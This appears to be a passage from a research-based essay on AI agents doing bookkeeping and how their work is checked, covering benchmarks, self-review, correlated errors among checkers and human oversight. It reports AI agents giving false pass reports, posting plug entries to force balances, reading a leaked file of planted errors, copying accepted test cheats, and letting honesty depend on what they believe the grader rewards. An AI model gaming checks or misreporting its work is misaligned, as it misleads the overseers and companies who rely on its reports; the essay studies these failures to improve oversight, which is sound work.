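Scores are much higher on short tasks. *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark*, from the accounting software company DualEntry, covers 101 of them. In a typical bank reconciliation, the model is given a bank balance of $8,200, a ledger balance of $9,700 and a deposit in transit of $1,500, and has to give the adjusted balance. In the October 2026 round, two versions of Gemini 4 tied for first at 91.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2%, so the newest general-purpose models are not always the best at bookkeeping. One of the two leaders, Gemini 4 Argon, passed only nine of the twelve bank reconciliations, while Kimi K3.1 Pro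 passed all twelve.

Grok 4.5 passed 83.2% of DualEntry's tasks but fully solved only 4.1% of the APEX tasks on a single attempt. Part of the gap comes from grading, because DualEntry counts a score of 0.8 out of 1 as a pass, while a full solution in APEX must meet every criterion. The tasks also differ, since DualEntry's example states every figure the model needs, whereas an APEX agent has to work out which documents matter.

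In one APEX reconciliation, Muse Spark 1.1 did real work but still reported a false pass. When a law firm pays costs on behalf of clients and expects to recover them, those costs belong on its balance sheet as an asset. The agent compared the firm's list of these costs with the matching ledger account, and both were at zero. It reported that the related totals also passed and that the only correction needed was to relabel $2,950 of transactions.

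The firm had booked $23,500 of contract lawyers' fees as an expense when they belonged in that account. The fees were missing from both records, so the records agreed. The agent had found the bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover the money. It met 11 of the task's 24 criteria.

Benchek and colleagues sorted 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models by cause. None of the failures came from misusing a tool, and mistakes in reasoning accounted for 59% to 79% of each model's failures. For example, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 of restricted money. Models from different developers also made some of the same mistakes. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both took an incorrect cost variance from the same wrong source and posted it. This is a shared-cause error, so either model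 would be a poor check on the other in that case.

### A reported balance sheet and the entries behind it

The APEX grader receives only the agent's final answer. A test that also examines the entries can show whether the agent did the bookkeeping badly or did it well but reported it badly. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), published in June, introduces such a test.

Each of its 710 records is a bundle of documents, such as invoices, bank statements, contracts and tax certificates, for one accounting period at an invented business. Some documents are irrelevant. The model also gets the opening balances and a list of permitted accounts. It has to write journal entries, cite the documents behind each one, and report a closing balance sheet. In 230 records the documents contradict each other, for example because a bank statement's closing balance doesn't follow from its transactions.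 The correct answer is then to name the contradiction and not produce a balance sheet.

Tumpati and colleagues wrote the business scenarios and accounting rules by hand, and a program combined them into records and calculated the answers. A certified accountant reviewed 143 of the records and rejected none.

For each of the 480 consistent records, the researchers scored both the balance sheet the model reported and one they produced by replaying the model's entries through a fixed ledger program, which adds the entries to the opening balances.

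| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

The gap is between 26 and 41 percentage points for the last four models. DeepSeek Chat's entries led to the right balance sheet almost half the time, but it reported the right one for only one record in fifteen. Most of the six models were small or fast, and all are now somewhat dated, so the gap may be a different size in current models.

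Here the work is better than the report, which is the reverse of a false pass. The gap still matters to anyone who relies on a work report, because it shows that a model can write a summary figure without deriving it from its own entries. Such a summary is not evidence that the entries are correct. The remedy is simple, since any accounting program can add up the entries and print the balance sheet.

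Replaying the entries doesn't test whether documents support them. On a smaller set of 143 records, 52% of Gemini 3 Flash's entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Telling the model more firmly to cite correctly lowered this error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26, so the model had trouble choosing between similar documents.

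Accuracy also fell sharply as the bundles got harder. Gemini 3 Flash reported the right balance sheet about nine times in ten on the simplest bundles, which had roughly ten documents. It almost never did on the hardest, which had about 30 documents and several complications such as foreign currency and leases.

### Showing a model the difference it must remove

Tumpati and colleagues then added feedback from the ledger program. After a model submitted its work, the program compared the reported balance sheet with the replayed one and returned the difference for each section. A message might show current assets of $48,500 as submitted, $51,300 as replayed, and a difference of −$2,800. The feedback did not include the correct answer, and the model could revise its work once.

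Reported balance sheets improved by 30 to 33 points in the three models tested (Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen 3 235B). Of 45 cases where Gemini's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong, one round of feedback fixed 38, while generating three answers and using the ledger program to help choose among them fixed 13.

The same feedback made the models worse at identifying contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 52 points, Qwen 3 235B lost 17 and Gemini 3 Flash lost 13. Only 23 records in this test were contradictory, so these drops amount to twelve, four and three records. Gemini's drop could be chance, but Claude's is very unlikely to be. A second round of feedback raised Gemini's gain on balance sheets from 32.5 to 35.8 points, and its loss in detecting contradictory documents from three records to five.

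Tumpati and colleagues attribute the loss to what the message draws the model's attention to. If a model misses a contradiction on its first attempt, it next receives a list of amounts that don't agree. It then tries to make them agree, when it should check whether the documents can be reconciled.

Companies can avoid this trade-off by letting the ledger program calculate the balance sheet and never sending the differences back to the model. The model's first judgement about the documents then stays as it was. In these three models, the replayed balance sheet was already 26 to 31 points better than the reported one, which is nearly the full gain from feedback.

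Showing an agent the bank's total is riskier than giving it the feedback used in FinBalance, which compared two of the model's own figures. If the record is consistent, the honest way to fix a mismatch between those figures is to correct the addition. But when an agent sees that the ledger is $4,310 below the bank file, adding a plug entry is less work than finding and correcting the error. AccountingBench shows that some models make plug entries even when their instructions forbid it.

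Hiding the total altogether also causes a problem, because a bookkeeper who doesn't know that $4,310 is missing has no reason to look for it. It seems better to give the agent the unmatched payments, with supplier numbers and amounts, than a single figure to bring to zero. The agent should also report any contradictions before it sees a difference, and a program should save that first answer where the agent can't revise it. The final comparison can then use a figure that the agent has never seen, as with the auditor's blank confirmation form.

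### A rules engine that agents could ignore

*Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) tests models on auditing someone else's books, whereas the tests so far had them keep the books. Its software, malha, generates a year of invoices, ledgers and tax filings for an invented Brazilian company, plants errors in them, and scores the audit in reais, the Brazilian currency. Each missed error costs an estimate of the resulting fines and tax. For some errors, this estimate depends on the chance that the tax authority audits the company, which is set at 15% for the main results. A false alarm costs R$250 for the time someone spends on it.

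The first study used 30 companies with two planted errors each. A fixed program could find one of the errors, such as a duplicated entry, but finding the other took judgement, such as recognising a private expense recorded as a business one. The agents could make up to 60 tool calls per audit, and one tool ran a rules engine that checks for the first kind of error. The agents' instructions mentioned this tool, but using it was optional.

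| Who does the audit | Average loss per company |
|---|---|
| Nobody | R$24,360 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, rules engine optional | R$13,955 |
| Gemini Hydrogen, rules engine optional | R$12,331 |
| Rules engine alone | R$9,140 |
| Rules engine always, plus Gemini Hydrogen's findings | R$5,073 |

DeepSeek clearly did worse than the rules engine alone. Gemini also did worse on average, though with only 30 companies the difference could be chance. The engine caught the first kind of error, which a program can detect, at 28 of the 30 companies, but it had no rules for the second kind, which requires judgement. Gemini found 58% of both kinds, so it caught some errors that the engine could not but missed many that the engine would have caught. It lost R$7,099 per company on errors that a program could have caught, compared with R$4,723 on those that needed judgement.

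In about two out of five audits, the agents used up their tool calls and reported no findings. A manager who sees only the list of findings cannot tell such an audit from a clean one.

Theodoro and Theodoro obtained the last row by combining saved results after the study. They also found that the agents could open a file naming the kinds of errors planted, and had read it in most of the runs examined. They therefore treat the whole study as exploratory. Reading the file probably helped the agents, so it doesn't explain why they failed to beat the engine. But it may have inflated the 58% and therefore the benefit of adding Gemini's findings.

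A later run without the leak supports the same conclusion. On 30 new companies, GLM-5.3 Flash with the optional engine lost R$35,155 per company, compared with R$15,719 for the engine alone and R$39,086 for no audit. When the researchers ran the engine first every time and kept its findings whatever the agent did, the same model's loss fell to R$5,699. They also gave the model a searchable database, a record of evidence and images of the documents, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the compulsory engine.

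The record of evidence served as a control by rejecting any finding whose cited evidence didn't contain what the agent claimed. In an earlier version of the test, this control made no clear difference to losses. The models in that comparison raised few false alarms, and blocking unsupported findings can't catch errors that the agent never reported.

### Stronger rules did better than agents

The original engine had no rules for errors that needed judgement, but many such errors leave traces that a program can look for. Theodoro and Theodoro added four rules, including one that compares the month on a document with the month in the ledger. They tested the new rules together with rules that read scanned documents, at three levels of scan quality.

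| | Clean scans | Slightly degraded scans | Badly degraded scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules engine | R$15,719 | R$15,719 | R$15,719 |
| Best agent, with the original engine compulsory | R$5,699 | R$6,447 | R$5,986 |
| Stronger fixed rules | R$108 | R$1,858 | R$4,937 |

The stronger rules had a lower average loss than every agent at every level, although their lead on badly degraded scans is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison gives the rules an advantage because the researchers wrote the extra ones after seeing the earlier results, and some of these search for keywords that the program planting the errors also uses.

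A third study added an agent to the stronger rules and tested the combination on 60 newly generated companies with poor scans. The average loss fell from R$4,514 to R$3,835, though the difference could be due to chance. The agent found nine errors that the rules had missed and raised 123 extra false alarms. The combination cost less than the rules alone at nine companies and more at 45. Adding the agent lowers the average loss only if a false alarm costs less than about R$581. The figures do not include the added cost if a tired reviewer starts to ignore the alarms.

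The best arrangement in that study used the model only to transcribe each scan once, and the fixed rules then checked the text. Its average loss was R$682, and its loss was lower than that of the rules-plus-agent combination at 54 companies and higher at none. This study is also exploratory, because the researchers had committed in advance to treating it that way if their reference program missed any planted errors, and it missed two of the 123.

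Fixed rules can also fail when the wording or format of evidence changes. In a further test on 30 companies with clean scans, the researchers changed the wording of some evidence after they had finished the rules. For one kind of error, the only change was that the month on a delivery stamp was printed as a word. The rules found none of these 15 errors, while the agent found all 15. That one date format accounts for the agent's whole lead in the test, R$7,912 against R$15,426. Of the 45 errors whose descriptions were actually reworded, the agent found 20 and the rules found none.

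A second date pattern would fix the rule, but somebody has to notice that the rule has stopped working. A checking program's report after each run should therefore include the number of dates it couldn't read.

### What synthetic books leave out

FinBalance gives the models paperwork from invented companies as clean text. Tumpati and colleagues acknowledge that real bundles of documents have missing pages, handwriting, inconsistent names and scanning errors. They also fix the accounting policies in advance so that each record has one right answer, though two competent accountants at a real company may disagree about when to record a sale.

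*Finch*, a test of finance and accounting work, uses real files, including 15,000 from the collapsed energy company Enron. Its 172 workflows involve 1,710 spreadsheets with 27 million cells. Real files do not come with correct answers, so experts spent more than 700 hours annotating the tasks.

Most of the tests also stop after one period or one task. APEX freezes each company at a single month-end, so its agents, unlike the models in AccountingBench, never have to work from their own entries from the month before. Benchek and colleagues removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for more information. That was reasonable for a test without a person to answer questions, but in a reconciliation the most useful thing an agent can report may be that it can't explain a difference.

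Researchers choose how often errors appear in these tests. About a third of FinBalance's records contain a contradiction because the researchers wanted enough of them to measure, so the results don't show how often an agent's passes would be right in an ordinary month. The miss rate is more useful. Across all six models, 270 of 1,380 attempts on contradictory records, or about 20%, raised no flag. At that rate, even if the models never flagged a consistent record, the lack of a flag would multiply the odds that the documents agree by at most about 5.

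Results varied widely around that average. In 98% of attempts, the models correctly identified a bank statement that didn't add up, but they identified an unsupported claim for recoverable tax in only 23%. A company would need to know the rate for the kinds of errors found in its own data.

These later tests also don't measure how often current agents post plug entries. FinBalance counts surplus entries without recording their purpose, and the APEX grader doesn't receive the steps behind an answer. Researchers could measure this directly with a simple test. They could give agents a bank file in which twelve payments can't load, ask for a difference of zero, and count how often the agents list the twelve payments and how often they post a plug entry for $4,310.

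## Experiments on self-checking and on second checkers

Tests that score only the finished books show little about how much the agent's own checks contributed, because an agent might get the entries right at once and check them carelessly, or get them wrong and catch the mistake. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know whether the work was right when the agent checked it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (September 2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues worked this out from saved traces of ten models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

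### Replaying the first complete solution

Each model attempted 89 tasks three times. In one task, the agent has to finish a half-written mathematical proof and run it through a program that rejects invalid proofs.

Three language models then read each trace and marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution it could have handed in. They also marked whether the agent went on to check that solution, and whether the output of its first round of checks exposed an error. Luo and colleagues started a fresh copy of the computer, repeated the agent's commands up to the marked point, and ran the official test on the result. They could then compare the agent's check with the test result.

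| | Average of ten models |
|---|---|
| First complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.5% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61% |
| Correct solutions that passed the check | 90% |
| Reported errors where the solution really was wrong | 93% |
| Clean results where the solution really was right | 52% |
| Exposed errors that the agent went on to repair | 49% |

Many of the agents' checks were too weak. Listing a folder to see whether the expected file exists counted as a check, even though it passes whatever the file contains. Skipped checks are not the main weakness here, because the agents' standard instructions did not tell them to check anything.

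The table covers the checks, not the agents' reports of their work. If a command's output contradicted the task, the result counted as an error even when the agent overlooked it. An agent that misreports its results would therefore do worse than these figures. The figures are also approximate, because on 20 traces that people had reviewed, the three labelling models got every label right only 77% to 87% of the time.

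Checking and reworking still helped a lot. Only 32% of first solutions were correct, compared with 57% of final ones.

The stronger models caught a smaller share of their own errors. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got 12% of its first solutions right, and its checks exposed 70% of the wrong ones. GPT-5.5 got 49% right, but its checks exposed 50% of the wrong ones. This may be because a strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be subtle or come from misreading the task, in which case the model will probably test for the wrong thing too. However, GPT-5.5 fixed 75% of the errors its checks exposed, compared with 24% for Qwen3.5-9B.

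### Why a clean result was right only half the time

The 52% figure depends heavily on how hard the tasks were. Suppose an agent does easier work and gets 900 of 1,000 jobs right. If its checks have the same detection rates, 812 correct jobs and 39 wrong ones pass, so a clean result is right about 95% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the other rows:

| Jobs correct before the check | Clean results that are right | Reported errors that are real |
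|---|---|---|
| 32%, as in the test | 52% | 93% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 95% | 41% |
| 99% | 99.6% | 6% |

The check is equally good in every row. A clean result multiplies the odds that the work is correct by about 2.3, compared with 9.5 for the earlier hypothetical check. When 90% of jobs are correct before checking, a clean result lowers the chance of an error from 10% to about 4.5%. A vendor could then truthfully advertise that 95% of the work its agent passes is correct, so a buyer would need to ask how often the work is correct before any check.

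The last column shows that on easy work, more than half of the reported errors would be false alarms. An agent that can edit the ledger and is told to clear every difference might then change entries that were correct.

Detection rates may change on easier work, but this makes little difference. Even with GPT-5.5's lower detection rate, a clean result on work that is 90% correct would be right 94% of the time.

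### The same model, in the same session or a fresh one

The cheapest second checker is the same model that did the work. A company can ask it to review the work in the same conversation or in a new session that contains only the finished file.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared checking work in the same conversation with checking it in a new one. They had models write fixes for real software bugs and then rate whether the fixes were correct, and used the software's own tests to determine which fixes worked. When the fix appeared in a new conversation as an unlabelled proposal, the model rated a working fix above a failing one in about 99% of pairs. This fell to 92% when the model rated the fix in its next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response. In those two cases, ratings rose mainly for the failing fixes.

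Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the leniency. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the fix had little effect on its leniency, which seems to depend on whether the work appears in the model's own earlier turns. Moving the work to a new session is an easy remedy.

The leniency largely disappeared when Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's fix into the conversation as if the reviewer had written it. This is a problem for tests with planted errors, because an agent may catch those errors and still be lenient towards its own.

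A fresh session doesn't necessarily find more, however. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors:

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, same session, second review | 23% | 21% |
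| Claude, fresh session | 27% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |

On a score that combines both columns, the fresh session did significantly better than a second review in the same session, but not significantly better than the first review. Asking the same agent again therefore looks like a poor use of money.

Song's data are weak. Song excluded one run because 92% of the reviewer's findings appeared word for word in the script that created the result files. No raw output survives for the other Claude reviews. A program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing keywords in Korean, but many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted the errors those reviews found.

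Models do better when the question is specific. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and asked them to look for security flaws. They recognised 70 as vulnerable. But the test included no safe code, so a model that flagged every piece would have scored 100%.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Engineers had hoped since the 1970s that separately written programs would fail independently, so that a vote among several would hide any one program's mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs were harder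 than others, and programmers who had never worked together made mistakes on them, sometimes in different ways.

Language models probably have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items and gave about as much information as two independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

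It would seem to follow that a company should buy its checker from a different developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p* and *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*pq* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*))

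This is a more general version of the earlier shared-cause calculation. With two checkers that each miss 20% of errors:

| Change | Correlation | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Switch to a less similar checker | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Keep the correlation, but halve one checker's misses to 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They tested 15 openly available models on true and false statements, and for this comparison read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. When the researchers read the internal activity another way, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so measuring a particular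 pair is much more useful than knowing who made the models.

Song's experiment looks more favourable to mixing models, though most of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer. One fresh-session review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4, the best reviewer, found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52%, and the mixed pair's lead over them could be chance.

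Some shared errors can be found without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about a statement and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both statements, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It can't expose the rest, where both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one. A company could run the same test with "payment 4022 is in the ledger" and "payment 4022 is missing from the ledger".

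### Collect the findings instead of voting

A majority vote among several checkers can be less accurate than the best single checker. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

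Pooling several checkers' findings works better than voting when somebody can look into each finding. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Pooling also accumulates false alarms, which Litvak did not count.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions that Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper. Song's reviewers also had trouble with omissions. Claude in a fresh session found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. The twelve unposted payments are also an omission, and an agent that reads only the ledger has no entry for them to question.

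### What the checker opens

A reviewer can catch more errors when it can look at the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing one wrong figure, such as another company's number or one with two digits swapped, and limited how many figures it could look up. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. Each limit was tested on only 25 faulty drafts, but the catch rate clearly rose with the number of look-ups. For a bank reconciliation, a model from a different developer that sees only the agent's summary is likely to be a worse reviewer than the agent's own model with access to the bank file.

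A reviewer that has the tools to test a piece of work may not use them on it. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent reviewed 300 short programs and could run them. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. It ran commands in 171 reviews. In 168 of these, it first replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the program as submitted in just one review.

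The agent's verdicts on these short programs were excellent evidence, even though most of its test runs weren't. In accounting, those test runs would be like a reviewer building its own ledger from the bank file and confirming that it balances, without ever comparing it with the company's. Reviewers that can edit may also introduce errors. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes reviewers that replaced correct parts of a program with faulty ones, so a second agent is safer if it can report problems but not change the ledger.

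A fixed program avoids several of these problems because it reads every row and applies the same rule to each, regardless of who wrote the entry. Luo and colleagues give an example from the proof task. The agent's first proof looked complete, but the proof-checking program rejected it and identified the faulty line, which the agent then fixed.

Knight and Leveson's result still applies to fixed programs, because a person or an agent has to write them. If the agent writes the matching program and wrongly assumes that refunds appear in the bank file as positive numbers, the program will approve every wrongly posted refund. A person or a separate agent should write the program from the bank's own description of the file and test it on refunds, reversals and other unusual cases, where independent authors are most likely to make the same mistakes.

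### Human reviewers

People bring different knowledge to a review, but they miss many errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an experiment in which 203 scientific reviewers missed, on average, roughly two thirds of ten major errors. Only 32% of them saw that the conclusions lacked support in the results.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents and people on 1,000 known software bugs. The researchers chose equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code went into use and bugs they had missed, so the human catch rate of 50% doesn't measure skill. Claude Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed, counting only its top five comments. An agent working alongside the human reviewers would have raised the total caught from 50% to 82%.

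The same agents did up to 25.5% worse on one large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, so the agents more often needed knowledge of the wider project to find them. Bookkeeping errors are hard to find for the same reason when the right treatment of a payment depends on a contract or company policy.

Reviewing an agent's work seems to be harder when nothing looks wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or hidden defects. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal the problem or misread evidence that did. A better display may not solve this. The new display in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and made them more confident,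 but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

Seeing the model's answer can also mislead people. Participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answer showed no sign of this over-reliance. This supports the idea behind the auditor's blank confirmation form. A manager who adds up the exceptions before reading the agent's total is less likely to accept a wrong total.

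Another option is to review each step as the agent works. Users of the spreadsheet agent in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) approved or changed its actions one at a time, and found errors they would have missed in a review afterwards. This takes much more of a person's attention, which is what companies are trying to save.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that agents had submitted to popular public projects. It found that 84% had no recorded review or were reviewed only by other agents, although some maintainers may have looked without leaving a comment. Developers who do supervise agents often assume that code is correct once it passes its tests, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

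### Agents that copy an accepted cheat

Agents working in a team can also see how the checker treated earlier work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what agents learn from this treatment in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. In a typical experiment, each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass this test only by cheating, for example by returning the expected wrong answer. The instructions forbade cheating, and an honest agent could submit correct code or report the faulty test.

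GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents working alone cheated more often when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. Telling an agent that "the job is complete when the difference is zero" might similarly encourage plug entries.

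Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but cheating still spread. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 cheated themselves. The label probably discouraged some agents, but they could still see code in the record that passed the test. Honest warnings worked better when they came before any acceptance. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two.

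Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the task.

The habit carried over to new problems less when a fresh agent took over. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

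All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments the researcher planted the first cheat. Nobody has shown the same effect with ledgers. But an agent that prepares this month's reconciliation will often read last month's. If that file contains a $4,310 plug labeled "timing difference" and approved, the agent can see both how to hide a discrepancy and that the entry was accepted. When somebody discovers a plug, marking it as rejected may not be enough. It seems safer to remove it from the files that agents use as examples and keep a copy elsewhere for the auditors.

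### Training models to admit their failures

All of this assumes that the agent's account has to be checked from outside. Developers are also trying to make that account more reliable, for example by improving the agent's checks. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the small model on the stronger model's steps. Success rates on the terminal tasks rose by 10 to 17 percentage points in three models.

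Another way is to train a model to admit what it did wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a "confession" after its normal answer, listing the instructions it should have followed and whether it followed each one. During training, a separate score rewards only the confession's honesty, and an admission never lowers the score for the main answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a failure.

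One of OpenAI's examples resembles a false work report. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the counts correct, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. To judge an agent's reports, a company would need to know the share of failures that the agent doesn't confess, which also depends on how often it fails. If the model broke its instructions in half of the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its failures, but if it broke them in only a tenth of the cases, it failed to confess 44%.

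Confessions also became more accurate when OpenAI deliberately trained a model with a weak judge, even though the model learned to fool the judge in its main answers. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story. This result is a good reason to ask agents for a separate list of failures, and it suggests that training need not make reports less honest.

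The remaining misses limit what confessions can do for a reconciliation, because almost all of them occurred when the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake. An agent that knowingly posts a plug might confess, but one that takes "10,000 records read" to mean that the records were posted does not know it has made a mistake. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* adds that honesty may not stay the easiest option as models improve. If a model writes "this is fine", checking that statement is as hard as checking the original work.

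Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the program that scores a model's answers, rewards finishing the task, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

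| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would score well, which fits OpenAI's results with confessions, but its honesty depended much more on that belief. A model like this might confess reliably in tests that reward confession and still report a false pass in a finance department if it concludes that clean reports score better there. These were unfinished models, and the models companies can buy have had safety training, so the size of the effect may be very different in those.

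A company can run a rough version of this test by giving its own agent the same faulty bank file many times. In half the runs, it tells the agent that the manager wants a zero difference, and in the other half that she wants every exception listed. If the agent reports the twelve missing payments only in the second set of runs, its reports depend on what it thinks the reader wants. A model may recognise such a test and behave better than usual, so similar results in both sets would be weaker evidence than a large difference.

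## What agents' work reports say in real use

Logs of ordinary work avoid the problem of models recognising a test. Most public logs come from programming. Tools such as SpecStory and Entire save a developer's conversations with a coding agent, often with the commands the agent ran, and some developers publish these logs alongside their code. Companies rarely publish their bookkeeping, so programmers' sessions are the best available evidence of how agents describe their own work.

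### What developers complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find each point where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, then ran a second pass to discard findings that the conversation did not support. This left 16,118 episodes. Two people reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

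About 23% of the episodes involved an agent misreporting its own work. Typically, the agent said an upload or a test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it had not. Only broken instructions (38%) and misread requests (27%) were more common.

Agents seldom caught these problems first. Among problems of any kind whose outcome was clear from the log, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in 3% of cases, a figure that is low partly because the study counts only problems that a developer raised. Problems also tended to recur. When a session had a problem, the next session on the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% when the earlier session had none. A manager who has caught one false report therefore has reason to look closely at the next, even though some of the recurrence may be due to some projects being harder than others.

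Misreporting made up a growing share of the complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but this is weak evidence that false reports are becoming more common. When Tang and colleagues examined code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the share did not rise significantly in either group. Misreporting is a larger part of the complaints at the command line, and command-line sessions became more common in later months, so this shift may explain much of the rise. Complaints of all kinds also became rarer per developer message.

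A bigger limitation is that the data contain only the false reports that somebody noticed and mentioned, so they omit any false pass that the developer believed.

### Checking reports that nobody had questioned

In a November 2026 study of work reports, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Microsoft also checked reports that had not necessarily drawn a complaint. They randomly picked 500 sessions from SWE-chat, one of the two collections Tang and colleagues had used, and took one report from each where they could. Removing texts that were not clearly accounts of work left 435 reports.

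One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the trace up to that point, and another verified the result. A claim counted as faithful if the records supported all of it, including the conditions it mentioned and the version of the work it described. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they supported. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful. If the researchers could not decide from the records, they left the claim unresolved.

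Under these rules, an agent that has compared two totals may report that they agree. If it reports that every payment is in the ledger, the claim is unfaithful even if true, because matching totals can't establish it.

| Unfaithful claims found in the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 273 | 63% |
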